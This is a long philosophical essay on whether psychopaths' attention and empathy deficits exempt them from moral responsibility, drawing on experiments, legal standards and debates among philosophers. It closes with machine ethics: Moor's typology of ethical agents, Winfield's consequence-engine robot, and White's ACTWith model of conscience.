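Response modulation probably explains part of psychopathy in some people. Hamilton and colleagues concede that the original hypothesis does not easily explain why psychopaths sometimes respond abnormally to complex emotional material even when they are looking straight at it. The bottleneck and integration theories can account for these cases, because complex material contains several things to process at once. But this makes both theories harder to refute, since almost any task on which psychopaths do badly could count as complex.

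### Moral and conventional rules

Blair tested moral understanding more directly with the moral/conventional task, in which people hear stories about someone who breaks a rule. In some stories a child hits another child, and in others a child talks in class. The experimenter asks whether the act was wrong, how serious it was and why, and whether it would still have been wrong if the teacher had allowed it. Most people, including young children, think that hitting would still be wrong and that talking would not.

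In 1995 Blair reported that psychopaths did not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They treated all the rules as moral, and said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. But they were less likely than other inmates to mention harm to the victim when they explained their answers. Many philosophers took this as evidence that psychopaths know what is forbidden without understanding why.

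Later studies did not support this result. Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam failed to replicate it in 2010 with adolescent offenders who had psychopathic traits. Prisoners in Blair's experiment may also have called everything wrong in order to sound strict. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues prevented this in two studies, published in 2012 and 2014, by making prisoners decide which acts were morally wrong and which broke only a convention. Psychopaths did as well as the other prisoners. In another study, psychopaths also gave normal answers to trolley problems, in which one can save several people by sacrificing one. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, describe a decade of research on psychopaths' moral judgments as inconsistent.

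The task may not measure moral understanding very well, and Levy criticises it in *Psychopaths and blame*. In the task, rules count as moral if no authority can suspend them, if breaking them is especially serious, and if people justify them by the welfare of victims, but rules often have some of these features without the others. Pinching someone hurts, yet it is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched. Someone who believes that right and wrong depend on God's commands would fail the test of authority without being a psychopath. These are good objections, and they apply to the later studies too. Passing the task does not prove that psychopaths understand morality, but there is now little reason to cite the task as proof that they do not.

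Psychopaths may still have a narrower deficit in judging acts that cause fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy was more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about injuring them. People with more psychopathic traits expected frightening remarks to affect them less, and this partly accounted for their tendency to find such remarks acceptable. They seem to have judged other people's reactions by their own, which would mislead anyone who is hard to frighten. The correlations were modest, though, and the one for predictions of how other people would feel was only marginally significant.

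### Doubts about the diagnosis

Some recent critics think that researchers have been trying to explain deficits that psychopaths do not have. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review of 66 studies by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues. The studies tested empathy or emotion recognition in 5,711 people with PCL scores, and 89 per cent of the 1,672 results showed no statistically significant effect. Lack of empathy is an item on the checklist, so in most of these studies an assessor had already judged the psychopaths to lack empathy, but the tests mostly failed to confirm this.

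Counting results in this way is crude. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and 11 per cent is about twice the rate of significant results one would expect by chance. Larsen and colleagues could not combine the results properly because more than a third of the studies left out the necessary statistics. The most persuasive part of the review, however, is its finding that the studies best able to detect a difference found one less often than the weaker studies did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if psychopaths had much less empathy.

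Research on the brain has similar problems. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) mostly found no relationship between psychopathy and the medial frontal cortex, a region that many theories of psychopathy emphasise (*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*). Larsen suggests that reviewers make the neuroscience look stronger than it is by reporting results selectively (*The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, The MIT Press Reader).

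Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, concludes that research has never corroborated any of the common claims about psychopaths, and that courts should stop using the diagnosis. The Marshall Project (2025) expected experts who believe they have met psychopaths to be sceptical. It quoted the forensic psychologist Henry Richards as saying that every society has had to identify people who are habitually violent and exploit others. Green thinks the tests are at fault. Naming the emotion in a photograph is very different from responding to a partner's distress when there is something to gain by ignoring it, and a psychopath may have ordinary empathy that he can switch off when it suits him.

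Larsen's conclusion seems too sweeping, given the small but fairly general effect that Smith and Lilienfeld found. His review is also less damaging to Newman's hypothesis than to Blair's. People who are told to name the emotion in a face are in effect told to attend to the face. Newman would expect psychopaths to do well in that case, though they would also do well if there were nothing unusual about them.

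### Being able to notice and actually noticing

Success on a task is better evidence that a prisoner has a capacity than failure is that he lacks it, because a prisoner who fails may just be bored. Psychopaths who react normally to a red box that signals a threat when told to watch the box can clearly process the threat. These experiments therefore suggest that they are unlike LH, who could not recognise his mother's face however hard he looked.

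But their success depended on an instruction. A father who hears his baby crying only when his wife tells him to listen has good hearing, but he can't safely be left alone with the baby. Hamilton cites studies in which psychopaths did poorly at taking another person's perspective and responding with empathy when nobody had asked them to. These studies are more relevant to moral agency than findings about electric shocks, because in ordinary life people seldom get a warning that they are about to hurt someone. If psychopaths can notice other people's distress only when somebody points it out, their capacity is much narrower than most people's, unless they can also remind themselves to look.

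We can't tell from the experiments which is true of any particular person. The results are averages, and with a correlation of .20 many psychopaths will shift their attention more easily than many people who are not psychopaths. The experiments also measure what happens in the first second or two. Something that does not draw a man's attention in two seconds may still do so in the next ten, especially if it is a person who goes on crying.

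Training designed around these attention problems may reduce both psychopaths' fear deficit and the behaviour that goes with it. Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman reported preliminary results suggesting this in 2015, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*. If the results hold up, the attention problems are at least partly a habit.

It is also hard to distinguish a psychopath who doesn't notice that he is hurting someone, and so lacks information, from one who notices and doesn't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. All the students had read the same description of the dilemma, so the difference is unlikely to come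 from a failure to notice the victim. But the participants were students, not prisoners, and they may not act as they say they would. A better test would give prisoners a goal, present unexpected evidence that pursuing it was hurting another person, and ask them afterwards what they had noticed.

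## Whether the psychopath's impairment rules out moral agency

Suppose a psychopath robs a shop at gunpoint. He has chosen a quiet hour, put on a mask and planned his escape, so he can reason about how to get what he wants. Some philosophers think this general capacity for practical reasoning is enough to make him morally responsible. Others think he must also be able to grasp moral reasons, such as the shopkeeper's terror, and act on them. Paul Litton's *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes this division and argues that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. They reach different verdicts only about someone who reasons well in general but cannot reason morally, and Litton doubts that such people exist. He argues that the ability to govern oneself by reasons includes the ability to understand and act on moral ones. If so, anyone who can't grasp moral reasons will have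 wider problems with reasoning too.

Many psychopaths have wider problems. *Psychopaths and blame* mentions a prisoner who planned to be both a surgeon and a pilot, among other things, although he was qualified for neither. But some psychopaths apparently carry out plans over many years and stay out of prison. If any of them cannot grasp moral reasons, the two camps disagree about real people. The first camp would count them as moral agents and deny that a moral agent needs any special ability to take in other people's suffering. Most of the debate about psychopaths is within the second camp, over whether they can grasp moral reasons at all.

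### Knowing the rules without believing them

Neil Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, and that some may deserve none. He accepts that they know which acts other people consider wrong. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, psychopaths did as well as the others. But Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the prisoners had to say how most people would judge the acts, and that they knew exactly half belonged in each category. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. Prisoners with high scores on the emotional items of the psychopathy checklist did somewhat worse, although the total score made no difference. Levy concludes that a clever psychopath can learn how people use the word "wrong" without believing, and therefore without knowing, that it is wrong to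 hurt anyone.

Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist living in a community whose moral rules she does not share. She can learn exactly what her neighbours forbid, but when she breaks one of their taboos, she does not believe she is doing wrong. (She may think it wrong to upset her hosts, but Levy sets this aside because the psychopath has no such scruple.) Similarly, a psychopath in a slave-owning society who doesn't bother to join the hunt for an escaped slave breaks a local rule, but we wouldn't blame him for it. Levy argues that when the same man breaks a rule against assault, he sees it the same way, as one more rule that other people care about.

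The comparison leaves out that when the psychopath hits someone, he can hear the victim cry out. On one standard view about awareness, knowing what makes the act wrong, in this case that it hurts, is enough for blame, even if he wouldn't call it wrong. Levy would reply that the psychopath doesn't register the pain as an especially important reason against hitting. That may be true, but it is a claim about how he weighs information he has.

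Levy's other argument concerns what he calls mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine oneself in the future. Psychopaths' poor planning and some evidence about their memories suggest that they are bad at this. Levy infers that they have only a limited understanding of what it is to be a person with plans. One psychopath said he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. Levy argues that killing a person is so bad partly because it cuts their plans short, and that someone who doesn't understand this cannot intend that particular harm.

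This argument is less convincing. People can talk like that because they do not care, not because they fail to understand. Levy acknowledges that psychopaths who pursue long-term plans may understand persons well enough. Even if he is right about the others, he has not shown that they are exempt. He compares what they do to hurting an animal that is not a person, but we blame people who torture dogs. Someone who could intend only that kind of harm would still be a moral agent, though his wrongs would be less serious than they seemed.

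### Failing to feel and failing to understand

David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to certain moral reasons, and that they are therefore not morally responsible for ignoring those reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replies that this argument conflates failing to share another person's feelings with failing to understand them. A psychopath robbing a shopkeeper may understand that she is terrified without sharing her terror. He then has the relevant information but is unmoved by it, which seems too easy a way to escape blame. If he doesn't understand what she is feeling, he may well miss a moral reason and has a much better excuse, but Shoemaker attributes only the failure to share feelings to psychopaths.

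Finlay thinks the evidence points to a failure of understanding, since psychopaths do badly on some tests of recognising emotions. Shoemaker told him in correspondence that he meant something in between. Someone blind from birth can know that the sky is blue without knowing what blue looks like, and a psychopath may know in a similar way that his victim is afraid. One rapist told Robert Hare that he knew his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant. The rapist was mistaken about something important, but he could have learned from what other people do to escape fear that they find it unbearable, just as a blind man can learn that drivers must stop at red lights.

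Finlay's distinction matters to the argument that a moral agent must be able to take in certain information, because only the failure to understand involves missing information. If psychopaths understand fear and pain but do not care about either, they may still lack something that moral agency requires, but this argument does not apply to them.

Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, bases a similar conclusion on a different incapacity. He argues that nobody is responsible for failing to act on reasons they cannot recognise as reasons. Psychopaths, he says, cannot see other people as valuable, so they cannot recognise reasons that come from other people's needs and interests, and are not responsible for failing to act on them. This exemption would be local, covering the robber's indifference to the shopkeeper but not, for example, his carelessness about his own health. Baxter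 accepts that a lack of concern is no excuse in itself, so he has to show that psychopaths cannot value other people, not just that they don't. Their behaviour alone cannot establish this, since someone who could value others but never did would behave the same way.

### Reduced or full responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, an article with the same title as Baxter's book, Glannon argues that psychopaths deserve less blame than other people but are not fully excused. They have impaired empathy, remorse and sensitivity to fear, and this impairs their moral reasoning. But they can work out how to achieve their goals, which Glannon takes as a sign that they also have some capacity to respond to moral reasons.

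Glannon's inference moves too quickly from instrumental reasoning to moral reasoning. A robber can be very good at opening safes without being able to see why he should leave them alone. The inference works better for a con man, who has to know what his victim fears in order to exploit it. But the con man's skill shows only that he can get information about other people's feelings, and the inference requires that he can also treat those feelings as reasons to stop.

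Katrina Sifferd and William Hirstein would limit reduced responsibility to "unsuccessful" psychopaths, roughly those with criminal convictions. They argue that these psychopaths have diminished mental capacities. According to *Psychopathy, Executive Functions, and Neuropsychological Data*, a reply to them, the evidence does not support this conclusion.

Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, doubts that psychopathy excuses wrongdoing, at least on present evidence. He thinks a responsible person needs "normative competence", the ability to recognise wrongdoing and to act accordingly. Serious impairment of either ability excuses a person unless they are to blame for it, for example because they chose to stop taking medication. Brink argues that psychopaths can recognise wrongdoing, since they rank crimes by seriousness much as other people do. Their self-control is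 more doubtful, since they often do great harm on a whim and at great risk to themselves. But Brink points out that they often behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is watching, which suggests that they can control themselves and often choose not to.

It also suggests that they control themselves for the wrong reasons. A dog may stay off the sofa while its owner is in the room, but this does not make it a moral agent. A psychopath who behaves well when watched may likewise be responding only to the risk of getting caught. Brink could answer that self-control is much the same ability whatever one uses it for, so a man who can hold back because of a camera can also hold back because of someone's pain, provided he recognises the pain as a reason. This is plausible, but it makes his moral agency depend on whether he does recognise it. Finlay even doubts that the threat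 of punishment works well on psychopaths. He suggests that they are bad at imagining their own future feelings for the same reason that they are bad at imagining other people's, and that they might therefore be morally responsible without being fit for punishment.

Heidi Maibom argues that psychopaths are fully responsible for their actions. She accepts that they have deficits in empathy and practical reasoning, but argues that they still have the abilities needed for moral understanding. She also denies that people have to understand harm through empathy. In her view, someone who believes that God forbids murder understands the prohibition deeply enough to be held responsible. Maibom also argues that psychopathy is a moral disorder. By her count, at least 15 of the 20 items on Hare's checklist describe moral failings, and she thinks that excusing a criminal because of them would amount to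 excusing him because he is bad.

Her point about religious belief is good, but the argument about badness is weaker, because describing someone's conduct in moral terms does not show that he is a moral agent. A two-year-old can be selfish, impulsive and remorseless. We call the adult bad and not the toddler because we assume that the adult could have understood why he should behave differently, an assumption that philosophers on the other side reject. Maibom herself allows that psychopaths might qualify for an excuse under the American Model Penal Code, which requires only that the accused lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate that the act was wrong.

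### Noticing only when told to look

Psychopaths react normally to some threats when an experimenter directs their attention to the threat. Directing their attention also seems to help them recognise other people's emotions. *Legal Responsibility*, a chapter on psychopaths and the criminal law, describes a study by Mark Dadds and colleagues in which children with psychopathic traits had trouble recognising emotions in photographs of faces. They were looking at the mouth, which shows less about emotion than the eyes do. When the researchers told them to look at the eyes, they did as well as other children.

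In another study, by Lindsey Drayton and colleagues, people counted dots on a screen that also showed a human figure. Most people counted more slowly when the figure could see a different number of dots than they could, because they couldn't help taking in its point of view. Psychopaths did not slow down. They apparently failed to register what the figure could see, though this does not mean they couldn't have worked it out if asked.

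Jurjako and Malatesti (2017), in *Neuropsychology and the Criminal Responsibility of Psychopaths*, argue that a person who takes in information only when something directs his attention to it has a capacity that is hard to use, rather than no capacity at all. They point out that a diagnosis of psychopathy would be informative about someone's responsibility for a crime only if it came with incapacities that persist across many situations. They also distinguish a general capacity from the specific capacity to use it on a given occasion. A sleeping pianist, for example, has the general capacity to play but lacks the specific one. On their view, psychopaths have the general capacity to appreciate moral considerations and rarely lack the specific one. For example, a psychopathic bank robber may misread the clerk's face, but he can hear her scream and see her put up her hands.

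Brink makes a related point about a colour-blind driver, who can't see that the light is red but can see that the top light is on. His colour-blindness therefore doesn't excuse him if he drives through it. Brink also considers Joseph Newman's suggestion that most people are automatically aware of their commitments and the consequences of their actions, while psychopaths may become aware of them only with effort. He replies that something can be harder for one person than for others without being hard, and that even a hard task may leave someone a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A quick-tempered man has to make more effort than his neighbours not to shout at people, but they can still expect him to make it.

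The colour-blind driver knows that he cannot see a difference that matters, so he checks the position of the light. The man with the temper knows that he has one. A psychopath may not realise that he has missed anything, or, if he does, may not understand why he should take the trouble to look. That he could have noticed the clerk's fear by paying attention supports treating him as a moral agent only if he was able to see why her fear deserved attention.

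*Legal Responsibility* turns this into an argument about childhood, using James Blair's theory that children learn not to hurt people because other people's distress upsets them. A child who does not respond to distress automatically may grow up without ever understanding what is wrong with hurting people. He might then be like someone whose brain can learn language but who never learned one. As an adult, he may react normally when an experimenter points him to the right cue, but that would not show that he has the moral understanding he failed to acquire as a child. And if he never became able to understand what he ought to do, we could not say that he ought to have paid more attention. Kant similarly wrote that nobody can have a duty to acquire a conscience, because someone without one could not conceive of the duty.

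In *Are Psychopaths Legally Insane?*, Jefferson and Sifferd (2018) think that some psychopaths can make up for emotional deficits by directing their attention, but concede that this matters less if the deficits have already stunted their moral understanding. So the attention experiments do not settle the question. They are good evidence that many psychopaths can detect fear and distress, and that this impairment is partial. They are much weaker evidence about whether psychopaths can treat another person's distress as a reason, because the experimenter's instructions gave them a reason to look.

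The developmental argument is only a hypothesis. It predicts that adult psychopaths have a poor understanding of morality, and the best-known evidence for that has not held up well. It probably doesn't apply to all psychopaths either, since a prisoner can score zero for lack of empathy and still reach the threshold for psychopathy. Jefferson and Sifferd add that the more anxious, "secondary" psychopaths may have no general lack of emotion, and they conclude that the diagnosis is at best a reason for a court to order further tests. It seems right to presume that people with the diagnosis are moral agents, and to make exceptions only for individuals who never appear to care about other people's suffering, however clearly someone points it out to them.

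### Autistic people and a second route to moral judgment

In a 2002 article called *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that a lack of empathy is not what stops psychopaths from being moral agents. She used autistic people as a counterexample. Many of them find it hard to tell what other people are thinking or feeling, yet many are highly conscientious. Kennett argued that they reach moral judgments by working out explicitly what other people would probably want, looking for consistent rules, and trying to follow them. She took this to support Kant against Hume, who thought that morality depends on sympathy. On her view, people are moral agents because they are concerned to act on good reasons, a concern that conscientious autistic people have and psychopaths lack.

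Brink gives an example of such a route from David Finch, who has Asperger's syndrome and wrote *The Journal of Best Practices*. Finch listed things to do and avoid when dealing with other people, then tried to make them habits. Someone who can't see from his wife's face that she is upset might learn that she usually is when she stops talking at dinner, and he can ask her whether something is wrong. This takes longer than reading her face, and he will sometimes be wrong, but he finds out what he needs to know to apologise.

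In 2014 Elisa Aaltola replied to arguments like Kennett's by distinguishing two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else feels, and affective empathy is the tendency to feel something in response, such as distress at their distress. Aaltola argued that autistic people have trouble mainly with the first and psychopaths mainly with the second. An autistic man may feel terrible once he realises that he has hurt a friend, whereas a psychopath may realise it sooner and feel nothing. If this is right, autistic people are no counterexample to the view that moral agency depends on emotion, because they have the relevant emotional response.

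This is a strong reply to the claim that autistic people manage without empathy, but it doesn't refute Kennett's view about what motivates them. Someone can feel awful when a friend cries and also care about acting consistently, and it is hard to tell which leads him to apologise. Autistic people who have little affective empathy but are still conscientious would support Kennett, and there may well be some, since autistic people differ from one another at least as much as other people do.

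The contrast between psychopaths and autistic people is also less clear-cut than Aaltola's argument suggests. Psychopaths have passed some advanced tests of mind-reading that autistic people fail, but *Legal Responsibility* reports that psychopaths did worse than others at following the feelings of several characters through a fifteen-minute film.

The claim that autistic people lack empathy was never well supported. One common questionnaire lowers a person's empathy score if they say they find it hard to know what to do in social situations, which a shy but kind person might also say. In 1996 Blair found that autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, even when they failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured how people's brains responded when someone they knew was in pain. The response was weaker in people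 with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and autism itself made no difference. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, so researchers who don't measure it can easily mistake its effects for those of autism.

Some of the misunderstanding may also be mutual. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that non-autistic people are often just as bad at understanding autistic people. He called this the double empathy problem. The size of the effect is unclear. In 2025 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 311 people pass a story along a chain, and the story survived equally well whether everyone in the chain was autistic, nobody was, or the two groups were mixed. The study tested communication, not empathy, but it counts against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at exchanging information with others.

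The comparison supports the view that a moral agent doesn't have to get information about other people's feelings in the usual way. A man who can learn that his wife is upset only by asking her can still take her feelings into account. He will do worse when there is no time to ask, and this may excuse a particular mistake, but it is no reason to doubt that he is a moral agent.

The comparison also shows why a second route to information may help a psychopath less. LH, who could not recognise faces, used his girlfriend's ribbon because he wanted to know which person was her. The autistic husband asks his wife how she feels because he wants to know. A psychopath could ask too, and most would understand the answer. If he could see why he ought to ask but doesn't bother, he has no excuse. If he cannot see why, he may be exempt, but then he lacks the ability to see why other people matter, and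 more information about them would not supply it.

Jefferson and Sifferd think a finding by Andrea Glenn and colleagues may mean that psychopaths have a second route to moral knowledge, one that doesn't rely on emotion. When psychopaths solved moral problems, they relied on different brain areas from other people, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in deliberate reasoning. But a psychopath who was only predicting what other people would say might use the same areas, so the finding doesn't answer Levy's objection.

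### Who has to prove it

Jurjako, Malatesti and Brazil (2023) write in *How to Advance the Debate on the Criminal Responsibility of Antisocial Offenders* that the debate about whether psychopaths are criminally responsible seems to have reached a stalemate. In 2017, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths had argued that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about responsibility until scientists have established what deficits psychopaths have. They compared philosophers who do this to lawyers debating the legal significance of knife wounds before the coroner has found any.

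*Legal Responsibility* replies that judges and juries cannot wait to decide what to do with the accused, so they need a rule for cases of doubt. In common-law countries the prosecution must normally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but many of them presume that the accused was sane and require him to prove that he probably was not. In 2013 the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed reversing this burden. The accused would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the capacities required for responsibility. Courts already treat automatism, the defence that sleepwalkers use, in roughly this way.

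*Legal Responsibility* defends the proposal and applies the standard of reasonable doubt to philosophical claims as well as facts. Punishment seriously harms people, so the state should be very sure that it is justified. It would be arbitrary to demand certainty about the facts of a case but not about the theory that connects them with guilt. Reasonable experts still disagree about whether moral understanding requires empathy, and the paper argues that this disagreement is itself a reasonable doubt, so the accused should have the benefit of it. Several weaker doubts, for example about a psychopath's empathy and his self-control, could also add up to a reasonable one. A diagnosis of psychopathy would not be enough for an acquittal, because the court would still need evidence about the particular person. The court could also decide separately whether to detain him to protect others.

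The proposal about evidence is sensible, but the extension to philosophy goes too far. Reasonable philosophers also disagree about whether anyone is ever responsible for anything, and Levy thinks that nobody deserves blame. If every serious philosophical disagreement counted as reasonable doubt, no court could punish anyone on the grounds that they deserve it. Gregg Caruso and some others welcome that conclusion. Anyone who doesn't needs a way to tell which philosophical doubts should count, and *Legal Responsibility* does not provide one.

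The argument is also about punishment, and the case for giving someone the benefit of the doubt is different when the question is whether he is a moral agent. *Legal Responsibility* allows that we may need less certainty to hold a psychopath morally responsible than to punish him, since blame usually does less harm than prison. Wrongly deciding that a man is not a moral agent also harms him, because people will stop asking him to explain himself and start thinking about how to manage him. They may see no point in accepting his promises, and if they think he is dangerous, they may lock him up for longer than any sentence he would have received.

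## Robots designed to predict and judge their own actions

Nobody can directly observe what a psychopath has noticed, but a robot's designers know what information it has and how it uses it. They can also remove some of that information and see what changes. A few researchers have designed machines to predict how their own actions will affect others and to choose the less harmful ones. If such a machine has information about what it is doing and whom this affects, what else would it need to be a moral agent?

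### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor divided machines into four kinds, which White describes in order of autonomy in *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a factory robot that puts people out of work. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cockpit instrument that warns pilots of danger, has ethical considerations built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. Moor doubted that robots would reach the fourth level and thought designers should aim for the third.

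His definition of an explicit agent is close to what a moral capability requires, because it mentions both ethical information and a variety of situations. He also suggested a test: if a robot could justify its ethical decisions as persuasively as good human decision-makers justify theirs, we could infer that it was competent in that area. But a machine might justify decisions very well and still not act on its justifications.

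White objects that Moor measures machines against people without first explaining what moral agency consists of in people. Moor has not shown that everyone is above the third kind, and some people may belong to it or even to the second. The objection is fair, because a man who obeys the rules his parents drilled into him without ever thinking about them is not obviously more than an implicit agent.

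### A robot that simulates its own actions

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the best-known robot designed to predict and judge its own actions. The robot is called A, after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. An ordinary controller steers A towards a goal, and a separate "consequence engine" simulates what would happen if A took each of its possible next actions. The simulation includes anyone else nearby, and the engine scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

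Winfield and colleagues explain the method with a woman who is walking towards a hole, while a robot nearby has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then uses a short rule to choose its action. If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the one that is least dangerous for her. Here it moves ahead and to the right because it may then bump into her before she reaches the hole, even though a collision is worse for the robot than standing still.

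The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one of which, H, stood in for the woman. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A motion-tracking system supplied A with its own position and H's, and a laptop ran the simulations. H could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole. Every half-second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The simulations had H continuing in a straight line, which was not quite accurate, but the frequent updates corrected for this.

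In the first trial, A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. A went round the hole every time. In the second trial, H was heading for the hole. A left its route and moved into H's path, H turned aside to avoid a collision, and A then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not report the number of runs.

The third trial added another robot, H2, and both H and H2 started out towards the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time, both 9 per cent of the time, and neither about 42 per cent of the time. In one of the runs where it saved neither, A ran out of time trying to save both at once, which Winfield (2014) calls "dithering" in *On internal models, part 2*. The successes depended partly on luck, because the robots never started from exactly the same place at exactly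 the same moment. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them slightly earlier, and A went to that one. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they decided not to because they thought such a rule should be chosen on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones.

A failed in these cases despite having the positions of both robots and a forecast for each. Its consequence engine started afresh every half-second and kept no record of which robot A had been heading for. A lifeguard who sees two people drowning at the same distance will usually pick one and keep swimming. If A had chosen a robot by coin toss and remembered the result, it would probably have saved at least one far more often.

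Winfield and colleagues point out that the robot works normally without the consequence engine. If they switched the engine off, A would still steer and avoid obstacles, but it would no longer turn aside for a robot in danger. This would be an unusually clear case of a specific impediment, because A cannot rescue anyone without the information the engine provides. How A gets its information matters much less. It takes H's position from the tracking system rather than its own sensors, and this works just as well, much as LH could recognise his girlfriend by her ribbon.

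Switching the engine on does not make A a moral agent, however. Its designers decided that holes are dangerous and that danger to H counts for more than danger to A. If they changed the rule to select the action most dangerous to H, A would use the same information to keep H heading for the hole. A also has nothing like a general moral capability, because it can detect only one kind of harm in one small arena and its model of the world is fixed in advance.

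Winfield says that the robot appears to implement two of Asimov's laws, but he doesn't claim that an ethicist would call it ethical. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes a suggestion that one could describe it as attending to one kind of moral consideration, without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered. That description seems accurate. On Moor's scale, A falls somewhere between an implicit and an explicit agent. It works out which action would harm H, but it can't resolve a conflict between two equal claims.

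In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) presents this kind of simulation as a possible route to "functional self-awareness". A's model of itself is very limited, though. It represents where A is, where A could go and what would then happen to H, so it covers what A is doing and whom this affects, but not why A does it. This omission matters little, since people can also be moral agents while being wrong about their own motives.

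Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

### White's model of conscience

White thinks a machine whose designers simply supply its moral rules can never be a moral agent, and calls such a machine "a very complicated thermostat". In his view, a moral agent has to form its own principles, or at least test the ones it is given against experience and revise them. He argues that people do this through conscience, and that engineers could build a conscience if they understood it as a way of processing information. He favours hybrid designs, in which a neural network learns from experience but can also take in rules from outside.

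White (2008), in *Conscience*, introduced his ACTWith ("As-if Coming-to-Terms-With") model, in which conscience compares situations. Every agent has needs and prefers situations in which it can meet them with little effort. For example, once White had got used to having a television remote control, he felt uncomfortable whenever he lost it and had to cross the room to change the channel. He pictures conscience as a spring stretched between the agent's current situation and a better one, with the tension moving the agent to act.

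An agent can also make this comparison with someone else's situation, which White divides into two operations. The "as-if" operation is feeling what it would be like to be in the other person's place, and "coming to terms with" the situation is working out explicitly what it involves. Each operation can be open or closed to the other person. White bases the open setting on research into mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same, and the closed setting on research into disgust. Combining the operations and settings gives four modes, which he illustrates with types of people who are stuck in one mode.

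| Feeling | Understanding | White's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | A policeman who lets people off if they meant no harm |
| Closed | Open | A policeman who records what people tell him and applies the law regardless |
| Open | Open | A saint |
| Closed | Closed | A selfish, calculating or psychopathic person |

A healthy agent goes through all four in a cycle. White imagines a man walking down an icy street who meets a sick, ragged man warming himself over a steaming manhole cover. The passer-by first draws on his own experience of the cold to feel what this must be like. Then he looks for clues, or asks, and tries to see the situation as the other man does. Next he takes in what he has learned and forms a judgment. Finally he closes himself off again, perhaps gives the man some money, and moves on. A different passer-by feels disgust and closes himself off immediately. His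 cycle keeps running, but he uses it to think about his own past and future, such as a trip to Disney World.

White explains psychopathy as a habit of staying closed in this way. Like the attention theories, his account traces psychopathy to what a person fails to process, but it attributes the failure to habit rather than a narrow focus. In *An information processing model of psychopathy and anti-social personality disorders*, White (2012) regards psychopathy as a family of related disorders and argues that a complete map of the brain mechanisms behind it would help only with identifying and treating individuals, while a model of how psychopaths process information would have wider uses. According to *Without Conscience*, an earlier abstract of the same work, researchers could use the model to simulate what happens when psychopaths lead families, companies or governments.

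The model fits some psychopaths better than others. A con man's understanding is open and only his feelings are closed, so he would belong in the same row as the strict policeman.

White is inconsistent about whether being closed disqualifies someone from moral agency. He writes that the man who walks past has a heart only for himself and fails to be truly a "moral" agent. Yet in two footnotes he says that, strictly speaking, nobody is ever without a conscience, and that people become immoral by habit when they often fail to use the right modes at the right times. The footnotes fit the model better, since everyone must pass through the fully closed mode to act. The passer-by could have stopped and asked the man he passed how he was, so he has a moral capability that he doesn't use. If "moral" in the first remark means "morally good", the two statements are compatible, and psychopaths are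 moral agents who behave badly.

White comes closer to disqualifying psychopaths when he discusses Kant. He says we can't expect morality from an agent that was prevented, by accident or design, from acquiring the terms it needs to make moral evaluations. This is an information-processing condition, and it would exempt a being that could never become open to other people's situations. But White does not say that psychopaths are such beings, and his footnotes suggest they are not.

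Nobody seems to have built the model. White says the only way to test it is to build it, and that he can't be sure it would work. In 2012 he still described simulation and testing as possibilities. So we don't know whether a machine that repeated this cycle many times would arrive at the principle White expects, that one shouldn't put others in situations one wouldn't seek for oneself.

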